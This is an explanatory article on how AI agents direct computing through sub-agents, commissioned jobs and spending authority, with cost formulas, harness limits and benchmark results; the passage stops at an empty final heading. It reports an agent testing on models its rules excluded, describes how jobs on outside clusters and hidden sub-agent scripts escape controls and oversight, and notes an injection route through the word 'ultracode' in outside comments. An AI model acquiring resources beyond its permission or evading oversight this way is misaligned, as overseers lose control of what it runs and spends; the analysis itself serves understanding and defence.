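# How AI agents gain computing resources through sub-agents, commissioned jobs and spending

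## What computing does an AI agent use, and what can it direct?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. Given a task, it calls tools (programs that search the web, edit files or run commands) and reads the results, repeating this until it makes no more tool calls. Running the model takes computing, which somebody pays for. A tool can also start further computing, such as another agent, a program that runs overnight on a cluster of processors, or a server that the agent rents by the hour. An agent can therefore start much more computing than its own model uses, whether or not anyone agreed to it. How much more depends on its tools and on the money and credentials behind them.

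### From text to a running process

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines as small units such as a word or a piece of a word. Anthropic's *Pricing*, the price list for its Claude models, puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens and the PDF of a research paper at about 125,000. Running a trained model to produce output is called inference, and providers usually charge for it by the token. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $4 per million tokens the model reads and $20 per million it writes.

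Inference produces only text. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Ordinary software around the model does the running, and engineers call that software the harness. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes it as the layer that provides the tools and manages what text the model sees. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are both harnesses. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, follows a request through Codex and shows where each step happens.

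A user asks Codex, which runs on the user's own computer, for an architecture diagram in a project's README file. Codex assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, a list of tools, a note on which files and network connections commands may access, the current folder, and the user's request. One tool, `shell`, runs commands. Codex sends the prompt over the internet to OpenAI's servers, which convert it to tokens and run the model. The model's reply contains some reasoning and a tool call, which is structured text that names the `shell` tool and gives the command `cat README.md` to print the file. Nothing has happened to the user's files yet. Codex then runs the command as a process on the user's machine, appends the printed text to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back to the servers, which run the model again. The loop stops when the model produces a message for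 the user with no tool call.

A harness can intervene after the model makes a request and before a process starts. It can prompt the user for approval or block the call. If it blocks the call, the model receives a rejection instead of a result and usually tries something else.

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* gives a more ordinary example, a request to fix some failing tests. The agent runs the tests and gets three failures, reads two files, edits one of them, runs the tests again and reports success. This takes four rounds of inference, and each round resends the earlier conversation, so the total amount of text sent grows roughly with the square of the conversation's length, as Bolin acknowledges. Providers reduce the cost by reusing earlier computation for the unchanged part of the prompt. For Opus 5.5, Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens for that part instead of $4. Even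 with this discount, inference alone costs a significant amount in a long session.

The length of a tool call is almost no guide to how much computing will follow from it. A command that submits a training job to a cluster can be only slightly longer than `cat README.md`, which prints a file and uses almost no computing. In both cases, the model produces a few dozen tokens and the harness then starts a process. According to Anthropic, Claude Code gives the agent access to any command that its user could run from the terminal.

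### Two machines and two bills

In Bolin's example, the model ran in OpenAI's data centre and the command ran on the user's computer. This is the usual arrangement with commercial models. However, Codex can send its requests to any server that offers the right interface, so a user with enough hardware could presumably run the model locally too. For certain tools, the provider also runs the code. Anthropic runs web searches and some isolated programs on its own servers, while shell commands run wherever the customer's application executes them.

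The charges are split in the same way. For its service that hosts the whole agent, Anthropic charges for tokens plus $0.08 for each hour the session is active. In the price list's example, an hour-long programming session with Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, made up of $0.20 for reading 50,000 tokens, $0.30 for writing 15,000 and $0.08 for the hour. Anthropic also charges for code execution by time when a request uses it without web search or web fetch. The rate is $0.05 per hour for each container (an isolated environment for running programs), after an organisation's first 1,550 hours each month, which are free.

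Now suppose the command goes to a rented cluster. The cluster's owner bills for the computing, and Anthropic bills only for the tokens the model used to write the command and read the output. A manager who looked only at Anthropic's bill would miss the cost of the cluster.

*Singularity-Bench* (Zhou, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from late 2026, tested eleven agents on six tasks from the development of AI systems. One task was to design a language model and train it from scratch within 12 hours on four Nvidia GB300 GPUs (graphics processors, the chips on which most AI work runs). A GPU-hour is one GPU used or reserved for one hour, so each agent had 48 GPU-hours available. The agents' model calls for this task cost between $0.44 and $44.70. The cheapest attempt failed. The most expensive, by Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, produced the best model of the eleven and beat the human-built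 reference. The published costs exclude the hardware, which was the same for every agent.

The 48 GPU-hours are a limit that the researchers set, and an agent could leave chips idle. Still, the whole benchmark took about 4,000 GPU-hours, or around 350 per agent. The model bill for all six tasks ranged from $4.36 to $425.41 per agent, so token spending is a poor guide to how much other computing an agent uses.

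### Adding it up

It helps to have names for the parts. The ones below are home-made bookkeeping and not an industry standard.

*Own consumption*, written I, is the inference spent on the lead agent's own model calls. The lead agent is the one that divides up the work, starts other agents where it needs them and combines their results. Each agent that it starts is a sub-agent, with its own instructions and its own conversation, and *sub-agents' inference*, S, is what their model calls consume. The harness supplies a tool for starting them. *Commissioned compute*, C, is computing that runs because an agent ordered it and that does not consist of model calls by the agent or its sub-agents: a training run, say, or a rented server. *Directed compute*, D, is the total:

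$$D = I + S + C$$

The ratio D / I then gives the computing that an agent directs as a multiple of what its own model calls use.

In an invented example, an agent spends $2 on its own calls, starts five sub-agents that spend $2 each, and launches a job that takes 8 GPU-hours at $3 an hour. Then I is $2, S is $10 and C is $24. D is therefore $36, which is 18 times the agent's own consumption. The $3 price is realistic. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks the AI chip market, publishes a rental index for Nvidia's H100, an older chip than the GB300, and the index was $2.82 an hour in March 2026.

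A single command accounts for two thirds of the total in this example. Sub-agents are the more familiar way for an agent to increase its computing use. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that single agents typically used about four times as many tokens as chat conversations, and systems of several agents about fifteen times as many. But a sub-agent uses tokens throughout its task, and these appear on the same kind of bill as the lead agent's, whereas a commissioned job needs no further tokens once it has started.

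If a sub-agent starts its own sub-agents, their inference counts in S. If a sub-agent launches a training run, that counts in C, since D covers everything that descends from the lead agent. If an agent writes a plain script that sends ten thousand documents to a language model, one call each, those calls are inference, but they count in C because no agent makes them. If the script instead starts a second copy of Claude Code and gives it a task, the copy is a sub-agent, and its calls count in S. The total is the same whether calls are counted in S or C.

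The sum is in dollars because tokens and GPU-hours cannot be added together. As a result, when a provider halves its rates, D falls even though the machines do the same work. The ratio D / I is even more sensitive to prices, as the training task in Singularity-Bench shows. At the same $3 per GPU-hour (probably too little for a GB300), the 48 GPU-hours give a C of $144. If the whole model bill counts as the agent's own consumption, D / I is about 4 for Opus 5.5, with a bill of $44.70, and 289 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in Claude Code, with a bill of $0.50. Yet DeepSeek's agent directed slightly less computing in total, and it trained the worst of the ten models that passed. The ratio is best read alongside D, because a high ratio can mean either a large job or a cheap model.

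### Granted, overused or taken

Whether an agent is using a cluster as instructed or has broken into it depends on what people allowed, which this arithmetic doesn't measure. There are three cases to distinguish.

An agent can have a large D without having taken any resources, because a person may have granted them. In the training task, for example, the researchers gave the agents four GPUs for twelve hours.

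An agent with legitimate access may also use more resources than the user intended, without breaking any stated limit. Early versions of Anthropic's research system started 50 sub-agents for simple queries. The engineers found that the system was misjudging how much effort a query deserved, so they added rules of thumb to the prompts: one agent for simple fact-finding, two to four sub-agents for a direct comparison, and more than ten only for complex research. There is no sign in this episode that the system sought sub-agents for their own sake, since Anthropic had built it to start them and had not yet specified how many were too many.

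Finally, an agent may take resources without permission, by breaking a rule or getting around a barrier. Zhou and colleagues report a small instance from an informal run of an earlier version of one task. An agent built on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had to write a harness and test it only on certain models, but it used its connection to the provider to test on others too. This counts as taking because the rules excluded those models, even though no barrier blocked access to them. It is a single observation, and the paper gives no rate for such behaviour in ordinary runs.

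*Resource acquisition* means that an agent gains control of computing, money or access that it did not have when its task began. It can fall under any of these headings, and a user can explicitly request it, for example by telling an agent to rent a server.

The hard cases lie between overuse and taking, because users seldom spell out what they mean. OpenAI's Model Spec (October 2025 version) addresses this by requiring agreement beforehand on a "scope of autonomy" that covers the sub-goals an agent may pursue, the time and money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask. The document suggests recording the scope in fields such as a maximum cost and a latest time, and it binds sub-agents to the same scope. It also prohibits acquiring resources or starting sub-agents unless applicable instructions explicitly authorise it. This rule would settle many doubtful cases, but not that of Anthropic's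 fifty sub-agents, because the product's design authorised sub-agents and only a numerical limit would have ruled out fifty. OpenAI says its production models do not yet fully behave as the document describes.

OpenAI puts these rules at the level that no developer or user can override, together with a ban on accumulating computing power, data or credentials as a goal in itself. It keeps that level mostly for conduct that could contribute to catastrophic risks, injure people, break the law or undermine the order in which instructions take precedence. Computing is included because limiting how much one model runs does not limit the other jobs it can start. If a company caps the number of calls a model may make, or switches it off, a job that the model has already submitted to somebody else's cluster carries on, and so does a copy of an agent on a rented server with its own account. Some theorists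 argue that most aims favour gaining resources, so anyone who fears that an AI system might come to pursue aims its makers did not intend will want to know whether it could expand beyond the controls on its original copy. To do that, the agent needs more than the ability to write a command. It needs *spending authority*, the credentials, balances and permissions through which it can cause charges, or a way to get computing without it. It also has to keep its access after the owners of the machines notice the load.

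## How does a model start and manage other agents?

The most direct way for an agent to use more computing is to start another agent, which is simple to do. With a hosted model, the harness opens a second conversation with instructions for the sub-agent and sends it to the provider, whose servers run the same model or a cheaper one on it. The model itself doesn't have to be copied. An agent can request a sub-agent with an ordinary tool call, or write a program that requests hundreds. Some developers also train their models to divide up work, so that delegation depends less on the prompt.

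### A tool call for each sub-agent

In Claude Code, the model starts a sub-agent by calling a tool named `Agent`, which is listed with its tools for reading files and running commands. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the model also receives a short description of each type of sub-agent and delegates when a task matches one. One built-in type only searches and reads code, while another has nearly every tool and does general work. Users can add their own types by writing a small text file. In the call, the model specifies the type and describes the task in plain prose, and the harness then runs the sub-agent.

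Anthropic's research system, from June 2025, is an early example. It searches the web to answer open-ended questions. Suppose a user wants to know which companies were building AI agents in 2025. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it outside the conversation, so that the plan isn't lost if the conversation exceeds 200,000 tokens and the harness truncates it. It then starts sub-agents, typically three to five at once, and gives each a part of the question. Each sub-agent searches, evaluates the results, adjusts its next query and eventually returns a list of companies. The lead agent merges the lists and decides whether to start more sub-agents. Once the lead agent has enough information, a separate agent matches the claims in the report to sources.

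At first, lead agents wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". Given that instruction, one sub-agent researched the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. The engineers concluded that every sub-agent needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task.

The lead agent also has to decide how many sub-agents a question needs. Early versions started 50 sub-agents for simple queries, so the engineers added scaling rules that cover both agents and tool calls. A single agent looking up a simple fact should make 3 to 10 calls. In a direct comparison, two to four sub-agents should make 10 to 15 calls each, for a total of up to 60. The model can misapply these rules because they are instructions in a prompt, so a limit that must always hold has to be built into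 the harness.

In that system, the lead agent waited for a whole batch of sub-agents to finish before doing anything else, so one slow search could hold up the job, and the lead agent could not redirect a sub-agent that had gone off course. Anthropic expected to move to agents that work while others are still running, and Claude Code now does this by default. In Anthropic's toolkit for building agents on the software behind Claude Code, the tool call that starts a sub-agent returns immediately with the status `async_launched`, and the sub-agent's report arrives in a later turn.

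### A script that starts agents by the hundred

A model can make only a limited number of tool calls, because it must write each one and providers cap how many it can make in a single reply. Lumer and Paul (2026), in *Recursive Agent Harnesses*, study a way around this limit. In their example, an agent must answer a question that requires a judgement about each of 1,772 labelled entries in a 536,000-token document. An ordinary coding agent would write a script that searches for text patterns, which takes little compute but cannot judge what an entry means. In their system, the parent agent writes a Python script that creates one task per entry and runs all the tasks in parallel.

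Each task starts a complete harness with its own conversation, file tools, web search and ability to run commands. In earlier "recursive language models", a model calls itself on pieces of a long text, and the inner calls have no tools. The sub-agents work in isolation, and each writes its answer as a structured record to an agreed location. The script collects the records, and the parent receives only what the script prints at the end. For one to five entries, the parent uses direct tool calls because a script isn't worth writing for so few. Any sub-agent can write its own script to start another layer, up to a default depth limit of three.

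Starting sub-agents from a script also gets around limits that count tool calls, because the parent makes only one call, to run a command, no matter how many agents the script starts. Someone who reads only the parent's conversation would see that command and a summary, but none of the sub-agents' reasoning or actions.

It is less clear how reliably a model delegates in this way. Lumer and Paul report in their main results that the parent wrote a spawning script for all 199 test questions, but in their discussion of failures they report that it answered a few questions directly without one. These two accounts conflict, but in either case the parent nearly always wrote the script when the harness was built around doing so.

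In Claude Code, a model can start and manage other agents by writing a program. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* gives a short example in which a user asks Claude to check a website's code for missing login checks. Claude writes a JavaScript program that starts one agent to list the files in a folder, then starts one agent per file to inspect it, and finally returns the findings. The program runs in the background and keeps the intermediate results in its own variables, so they take up no space in the lead agent's conversation. Anthropic says each run uses dozens to hundreds of agents, while the ordinary delegation tool handles a few tasks per turn. In the example, the number of agents depends on the number of files in the folder, so neither the user nor the model needs to choose it.

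Users normally ask for a workflow, and depending on their settings, Claude Code shows them the plan and waits for approval. They can also turn on a setting named `ultracode`, which makes Claude plan a workflow for every substantial task. This setting removes the warning about large workflows and the usual cap on how many sub-agents can run at once. Typing the word `ultracode` in a request starts a single workflow. Until version 2.1.210, the word also worked when it came from outside the conversation, such as in a comment on a proposed code change, so a stranger could presumably have started a large workflow on the user's account. The word now works only when the user types it.

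### Training a model to delegate

In Claude Code, a prompt or a setting specifies when the model should delegate. Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, went further and trained Kimi K2.5, a model it released in January 2026, to delegate. It used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a numerical reward strengthens the behaviour that worked. The lead agent learned to split up tasks, while the model behind the sub-agents stayed fixed. By default, a lead agent tended to do everything itself in sequence, so Moonshot first rewarded parallel work itself and later shifted the reward towards completing the task. The resulting system, which Moonshot calls an agent swarm, can have up to 100 sub-agents, and no person defines their roles in advance.

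For part of its training, then, the lead agent earned reward simply for starting other agents. This does not necessarily produce a lasting preference for using more computing power, since the later reward depends on results. But such a model may delegate heavily without being told to, and a prompt rule that limits delegation has to counteract what the model has learned.

The *ultra* setting of GPT‑5.6 Sol is a less certain case. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) describes it as the model's highest-capability setting, which coordinates four agents in parallel by default and uses more tokens to get stronger results sooner. OpenAI also tested configurations with 16 agents. Developers can build something similar with a trial feature that lets the model start sub-agents and combine their work into one answer within a single request.

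At most settings, ChatGPT and Codex start sub-agents only when the user asks or when a project's standing instructions call for it. At the ultra setting, according to OpenAI's current documentation, ChatGPT can also delegate on its own initiative when parallel work would significantly improve speed or quality. Moonshot trained Kimi to do something similar. However, OpenAI's announcement presents ultra as a product setting and does not describe any training for delegation, so the behaviour could equally come from instructions in the harness. A user who selects ultra permits sub-agents in general but may not have a particular number in mind.

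### What a sub-agent receives and what it returns

A new sub-agent in Claude Code starts with the instructions for its type, the task description, and usually the project's standing instruction files and a note on the state of the code. It does not start with the earlier conversation between the user and the lead agent, or the files that the lead agent has read. If a user types "spend no more than $20" in the chat, the sub-agent receives this limit only if the lead agent repeats it. The exception is a *fork*, a sub-agent that starts with the parent's whole conversation. Forks suit tasks that need a lot of background, and they can reuse the provider's earlier computation on that text.

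By contrast, a sub-agent gets most of the lead agent's tools unless its definition restricts it. The few exceptions include the tools for asking the user a question and launching a workflow. It also gets the session's connections to outside services, so if the lead agent can operate a company's cloud account through one, its sub-agents normally can too. Sub-agents can probably also read passwords and keys stored in files on the user's machine, because they run commands there. They therefore get the lead agent's spending authority by default, but may not be told about limits the user stated in conversation.

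Permissions follow a similar pattern. If the user has switched off approval prompts for the main conversation, sub-agents also run without them, whatever their own definitions specify. If a sub-agent asks for permission and the user grants it for the rest of the session, the grant also covers the lead agent. Codex likewise gives sub-agents the parent's restrictions on files and network access. In an automated run with nobody to answer, a Codex sub-agent's request for new permission fails, and the error goes back to the parent.

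In Claude Code, a lead agent can send new directions to a running sub-agent, but no message from any agent counts as the user's approval of a pending request or changes the recipient's permissions.

Sub-agents that edit code at the same time may make conflicting changes. To avoid this, Claude Code can give each one a separate copy of the code, and OpenAI advises users to begin with tasks that mostly involve reading. When a sub-agent finishes, the lead agent receives its final report but not the rest of its conversation.

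A sub-agent's report can be a security problem because the sub-agent may have read a web page containing an attacker's instructions and may repeat them. Claude Code therefore scans each report for text that imitates the harness's own messages and changes it so that it reads as ordinary text. It also adds a header stating that nothing in the report carries the user's authority. The scan doesn't detect whether a passage is malicious, so the session's normal permission checks still have to stop any harmful action that follows.

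A sub-agent stops when it has produced its report, reaches its turn limit, meets an error it can't recover from, or is told to stop by the user or the lead agent. Stopping is often temporary. Claude Code keeps the sub-agent's conversation for 30 days by default, and the lead agent can usually restart it with its full history by sending it a message. If the user stopped it by hand, the harness blocks these messages until the user resumes it.

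A sub-agent in Claude Code can also end its turn while a command it started keeps running in the background. The harness notifies the sub-agent when the command ends.

### How quickly the numbers grow

When sub-agents can start their own sub-agents, the result is a tree. Let every agent start *b* others, and let *d* be the number of layers below the lead agent. The first layer holds *b* agents, the second *b*², and so on, which gives a total of

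$$N = 1 + b + b^2 + \dots + b^d = \frac{b^{d+1} - 1}{b - 1}$$

for any *b* greater than 1. (Multiplying the sum by *b* and subtracting the original cancels everything except the first and last terms.) With *b* = 5 and *d* = 3, the tree holds 1 + 5 + 25 + 125 = 156 agents, and the bottom layer accounts for four fifths of them. A fourth layer would bring the total to 781.

This is the size of a full tree. Real trees should usually be smaller because most subtasks don't need splitting again, but the formula is still useful for judging a depth limit. Lumer and Paul's system has a default limit of three. If a parent started 1,772 sub-agents and every agent above the bottom layer did the same, the tree could in principle reach about 5.6 billion agents. The money or hardware would run out first, so a depth limit does little to control the size of a tree unless the number of sub-agents each agent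 can start is also limited.

Harnesses also count depth differently. If a harness counts the lead agent as layer 1 instead of layer 0, a limit of three allows only two layers of sub-agents, which shrinks the tree from 156 agents to 31.

*EFFGEN* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious approach, a framework for running agents on small language models in which software decides whether to split a task before any agent begins. The software scores the request from 0 to 10 on five weighted factors: the number of separate requirements (25 per cent), the length of the request (15 per cent), and the breadth of subject, the tools needed and the depth of reasoning (20 per cent each). One agent handles any task that scores below a threshold. The framework divides higher-scoring tasks and runs the parts in parallel or in sequence, depending on which parts need others' results.

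The scoring takes little compute and is predictable, but it is crude because it relies heavily on keywords. A request to "compare" two things scores 7 out of 10 for depth of reasoning, while a request to "list" them scores 3, so a change of wording could decide whether one agent runs or several do. Agents at EffGen's depth limit of 2 do their part of the task themselves and can't pass it on. With five children per agent, that limit allows 31 agents, about a fifth of what a limit of 3 would allow.

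A cap on how many agents run at once can reduce these totals, depending on whether an agent keeps its slot while it waits for its children. Suppose a harness runs five sub-agents at a time and queues the rest. If waiting agents give up their slots, all 155 sub-agents eventually run, in at least 31 batches, so the cap only slows the work. If waiting agents keep their slots, the five agents in the first layer fill every slot while they wait for children that can never start, and the whole tree deadlocks.

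Claude Code refuses extra sub-agents instead of queuing them. Once 20 are running in a session, the next call to the `Agent` tool fails, with a message telling the model not to try again. Suppose a sub-agent waiting for its children still counts as running. In the tree with five children per agent, the first layer then takes five places and 15 agents from the second layer take the rest. The other ten agents in the second layer fail to start, and so does the entire third layer unless a place becomes free. The tree stops at 21 agents, including the lead agent, and the agents that did start have to do the refused work themselves or leave it undone.

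The main settings in the two harnesses compare as follows.

| Setting | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Layers of sub-agents | Three by default; the user can change this | No setting in the current list |
| Sub-agents at once | 20 by default, with no cap under `ultracode` | The user can set a cap; otherwise Codex chooses |
| Total per session | No limit with the `Agent` tool | No setting in the current list |
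| Waiting | Sub-agents run in the background by default | Codex waits for all requested results, then combines them |
| Default model | The parent's | The parent's |

These settings change often. An earlier version of OpenAI's *Subagents* listed defaults of six concurrent agent threads and a nesting depth of 1. That depth let the lead agent start sub-agents but kept the sub-agents from starting their own. The current version still lists a setting for capping concurrency, but no longer lists a depth setting or a numerical default.

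The harnesses also differ in what determines a sub-agent's model, and therefore much of its price. In Claude Code, a model named in the lead agent's call overrides the one in the sub-agent's definition, even if it costs more, unless the user has turned on a setting that forces all sub-agents to use a single model. In Codex, the definition file takes priority, so a user who specifies a cheap model there will get it.

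Neither harness's concurrency cap limits the total number of agents that run in a session. With 20 places and five minutes per sub-agent, Claude Code could run 240 in an hour. Its cap can also be exceeded, because reviving a finished sub-agent takes up a place without checking whether one is free. *Dynamic Workflows (Claude Code)*, an unofficial guide, lists separate limits for workflows of 16 agents at once and 1,000 per run. The limit of 1,000 guards against endless loops.

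## What do sub-agents cost, and when do they help?

Today's harnesses allow dozens or hundreds of agents on one task, and somebody pays for the tokens each agent uses. Anthropic reported in 2025 that a single agent used 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system used 15 times as many, so the multi-agent system used about 3.75 times as many as the single agent. These are averages over different tasks, and people presumably gave the multi-agent systems harder questions, so 3.75 is only a rough guide to how much sub-agents add to the price of a given job.

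A team with Claude Opus 4 as lead agent and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 as sub-agents scored 90.2 per cent higher on Anthropic's internal evaluation than Opus 4 did alone. One task was to find every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms. The team found the answers by splitting up the question, while the single agent ran slow searches one after another and failed.

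Anthropic's engineers attribute this success to the fact that such systems "help spend enough tokens to solve the problem". On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, the number of tokens an agent used explained 80 per cent of the variance in scores. The engineers also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. The team of agents may have won because it used more computing, and a single agent with the same budget might have done as well.

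### Does the gain come from teamwork?

Researchers separate the two explanations by comparing a team with a single model that gets a similar amount of computing. A simple method is to ask the model the same question several times and take the most common answer. The attempts share no information, so any improvement over one attempt comes from the additional computing.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, applied this test to nine published studies. In one of them, by Choi and colleagues, five agents answered a question, read each other's answers and then answered again. Across 14 pairings of a model with a benchmark, this debate got 71.5 per cent of answers right, compared with 67.0 per cent for a single attempt and 74.7 per cent for a vote among the five agents' first answers. The discussion used more computation than the vote and lowered accuracy by about 3 points.

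The cost of a debate grows quickly. Suppose *K* agents debate for *T* rounds. Each agent writes an answer in each round, which makes *KT* answers, and from the second round onwards each agent also reads the other *K* − 1 answers from the round before. Measured in single attempts, the debate costs

$$k = KT + (T-1)K(K-1)r$$

where *r* is the share of an attempt's tokens that the model writes, with the prompt making up the rest. With five agents, three rounds and an *r* of one quarter, *k* is 15 + 10 = 25. A fair rival to this debate would be a vote among 25 attempts.

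In the nine studies, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found 123 cases where a team beat a single attempt and the same study also tested repeated attempts. In 53 of them, the team did no better than the repeated attempts, though many of these wins over a single attempt had been small enough to be noise. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than alternatives that sampled repeatedly or had a matched budget, and 1.2 points lower where the study had matched a specific resource. Six of the nine studies were sceptical audits, so these averages do not show how often teams help in general.

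Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a theoretical reason why splitting up a problem may not pay. Let *Y* be the correct answer and *C* everything that a single agent has in front of it, including its own earlier reasoning. In a team, agents pass on messages *M* that they derive from *C*. A message can't contain more information about *Y* than the text it came from, which information theory writes as

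$$I(Y;C) \geq I(Y;M)$$

An agent that makes perfect use of *C* can therefore do at least as well as a team that works from *M*. But real models lose track of material in long or cluttered texts, so a team that filters the text well could recover more of that material than a single agent.

Tran and Kiela tested this with four models and five team designs, on questions that require several facts in succession. They gave the single agent and the teams the same number of thinking tokens, which a model writes while reasoning towards an answer. The single agent was best, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for either side to reason usefully. At that budget, debating agents averaged 37.0 per cent and the single agent 29.0. Prompts didn't count towards the budget, and a team has to read them many times, so the comparison if anything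 favoured the teams.

Splitting a fixed budget also leaves each agent with less computing. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026), a theoretical paper, models an agent's ability as growing roughly as its computing raised to a power β. If five agents share a budget equally, each gets a fifth of the computing and has 5^(−β) of the ability that a single agent would have with the whole budget. This is 85 per cent if β is 0.1, but only 45 per cent if β is 0.5, which leaves the team a lot to make up by working together. Under a fixed budget, delegation should therefore work best on tasks where a single agent gains little from further thinking.

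### Agents that use tools

Tran and Kiela's inequality assumes the messages contain nothing from outside *C*. A sub-agent that searches the web or runs a test can bring back information the lead agent never had, so the inequality doesn't settle whether such sub-agents are worth their cost.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested tool-using agents in 260 combinations of benchmark, model and team design. On average, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than single agents, but the results varied widely. On a benchmark of a junior financial analyst's work, a lead agent with sub-agents scored 63.1 per cent against 34.9 for one agent, a relative gain of 80.8 per cent. On a planning benchmark based on the game Minecraft, every team design scored lower than a single agent. The worst design, in which agents worked without communicating, scored 17.0 per cent against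 56.8 for one agent.

The transcripts suggest why. In the finance task, one sub-agent looked at regulation and news, another at company filings and a third at the effects on operations, and none needed the others' results. In the Minecraft task, a single agent could look up a recipe, put the materials in place and craft the item in three turns. The team assigned the recipe lookup to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. But the lookup took no time and every agent could already see the inventory, so only the third agent had a useful job.

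Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that extra agents help when a single agent succeeds less than about 45 per cent of the time and hurt when it succeeds more often. A strong agent leaves little room for improvement, while coordination still uses tokens. If the rule is right, sub-agents should become less useful on any given task as models get better, and the strongest models in this study were from 2025. The 45 per cent figure is unreliable, however, because it comes from dividing one regression coefficient by another, and the coefficient for the number of agents is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rule did correctly predict whether extra agents would help or hurt in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark, though each combination had only 20 tasks.

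Kim and colleagues equalised budgets by matching the maximum number of steps and the average number of reasoning tokens, but this can't have covered all the tokens used. A lead agent with sub-agents had almost the same success rate as one agent but about a third as much success per token, so it must have used about three times as many tokens. The number of turns also grew faster than the number of agents. On the fitted curve, a team of six would take about 69 turns, against 7.2 for one agent.

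Giving the sub-agents a cheaper model can save money, as Anthropic did in its research system. On a web-search benchmark, however, Kim and colleagues found that teams did better with the strong model in the sub-agents and the weak one in the lead than with the reverse. Teams that mixed models under a lead agent also scored 12.6 points lower on average than teams that used only the stronger model.

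Yang and Shi (2026), in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?*, tested the 45 per cent rule on customer service. They registered their plan in advance and had six fairly small models deal with simulated airline, retail and telecom customers. In the team version, one agent planned and talked to the customer, one operated the database and one advised on company policy. The three shared a limit on written tokens, which the researchers based on how many the single agent had used. In a pilot, the single agent had read 57 tokens for every one it wrote, so a limit on all tokens would mostly have counted the team's rereading of the same prompts.

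The team's success rate was 28 percentage points lower on average. It was still 13 and 22 points lower in the two cases where the rule predicted a benefit. When Yang and Shi removed the ceiling, the team at best tied, while using 5.5 times as many tokens. The team's design was partly to blame. The planner never saw the descriptions of the tools that the database agent used, and when the database agent was ordered to change records, it followed the order exactly only about a quarter of the time. Yang and Shi built a corrected version but did not run the full experiment with it, so the size of the loss may be due more to this team's design than to the use of a team.

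### Who gets the processors

Zhou and colleagues tested sub-agents on a much longer job than a customer-service conversation, with hardware for the agents to share. The job, one of the six tasks in Singularity-Bench, gives an agent 12 hours and four GPUs to build a serving engine, the software that runs a trained model and answers requests. The researchers replay recorded requests from coding agents and calculate what the engine would earn per GPU-hour at fixed prices. SGLang, an established engine built by people, earns $8.18.

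Zhou and colleagues first let the lead agent decide whether to use sub-agents. Neither GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex nor Opus 5.5 in Claude Code started any. GPT-6.1 Sol repeatedly reminded itself not to use them unless explicitly asked, consistent with Codex's usual practice of leaving delegation to the user. The researchers then required at least five sub-agent tasks. They set no limit on tokens or cost, but allowed only one heavy GPU benchmark at a time. They compared each run with one in which the same agent worked alone at the same reasoning effort.

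| Agent | Income alone, per GPU-hour | Income with sub-agents | Model bill alone | Model bill with sub-agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5, high effort | $7.31 | $10.32 | $55.83 | $101.63 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, maximum effort | $9.70 | $2.09 | $42.78 | $69.86 |

The model bill rose by a factor of 1.8 for Opus 5.5, which got a better server, and by a factor of 1.6 for GPT-6.1 Sol, which got a far worse one.

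GPT-6.1 Sol started 18 sub-agents and gave each a single component or setting to improve. It kept all GPU work for itself, so by default the sub-agents had no GPU to test on. The project became a series of patches to the slow reference server that came with the task. When GPT-6.1 Sol worked alone, it had replaced that server within the first hour with one that splits each layer of the model across all four GPUs, so that they work on a request together. This time, a sub-agent warned in its audit that such a rewrite was no "safe flag change", and the lead agent kept the old arrangement, in which each GPU holds some of the layers and passes the request on to the next. The median request took 34 seconds, compared with about 8 in the solo run, and the server completed 209 requests, compared with 816.

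The lead agent used about 28 per cent of its tool calls to manage the sub-agents. Every GPU experiment had to go through the lead agent, which completed 8 full-length test runs, compared with 21 when it worked alone. The sub-agents accounted for $47, about two thirds of the bill. The lead agent's own spending fell to about $23, roughly half of what it had spent alone. Much of the sub-agents' output, including 81 files of notes, never reached the server.

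Opus 5.5 started only six sub-agents. Each one that worked on benchmarks or on kernels (the small programs that do a model's arithmetic on a GPU) got a GPU with a memory cap. Those that only analysed the problem got no GPU. Opus 5.5 also barred most of the sub-agents from starting the server or stopping processes. This let the sub-agents test their own work while the lead agent kept control of the server.

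Zhou and colleagues ran each condition only once, and results on this task vary a lot. Working alone at medium effort, Opus 5.5 earned $11.07 and cost $90.77, earning more and costing less than it did with sub-agents. In the solo run in the table, it ended its session after 7.2 of the 12 hours, so some of the apparent gain from sub-agents may have come from working longer. GPT-6.1 Sol's solo runs at lower effort earned between $1.55 and $6.29, a range that includes the $2.09 it earned with sub-agents. The logs are good evidence that the division of work mattered, but two pairs of runs can't show how much sub-agents usually gain or lose.

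If Opus 5.5's gain is real, the server would earn back the extra cost of the sub-agents in under four hours at the benchmark's simulated prices. The sub-agents added $45.80 to the model bill and raised income by $3.01 per GPU-hour, or about $12 an hour on four GPUs. A server can recover its extra cost over months of use, whereas a customer-service team has to recover it from a single conversation.

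### Bills in practice

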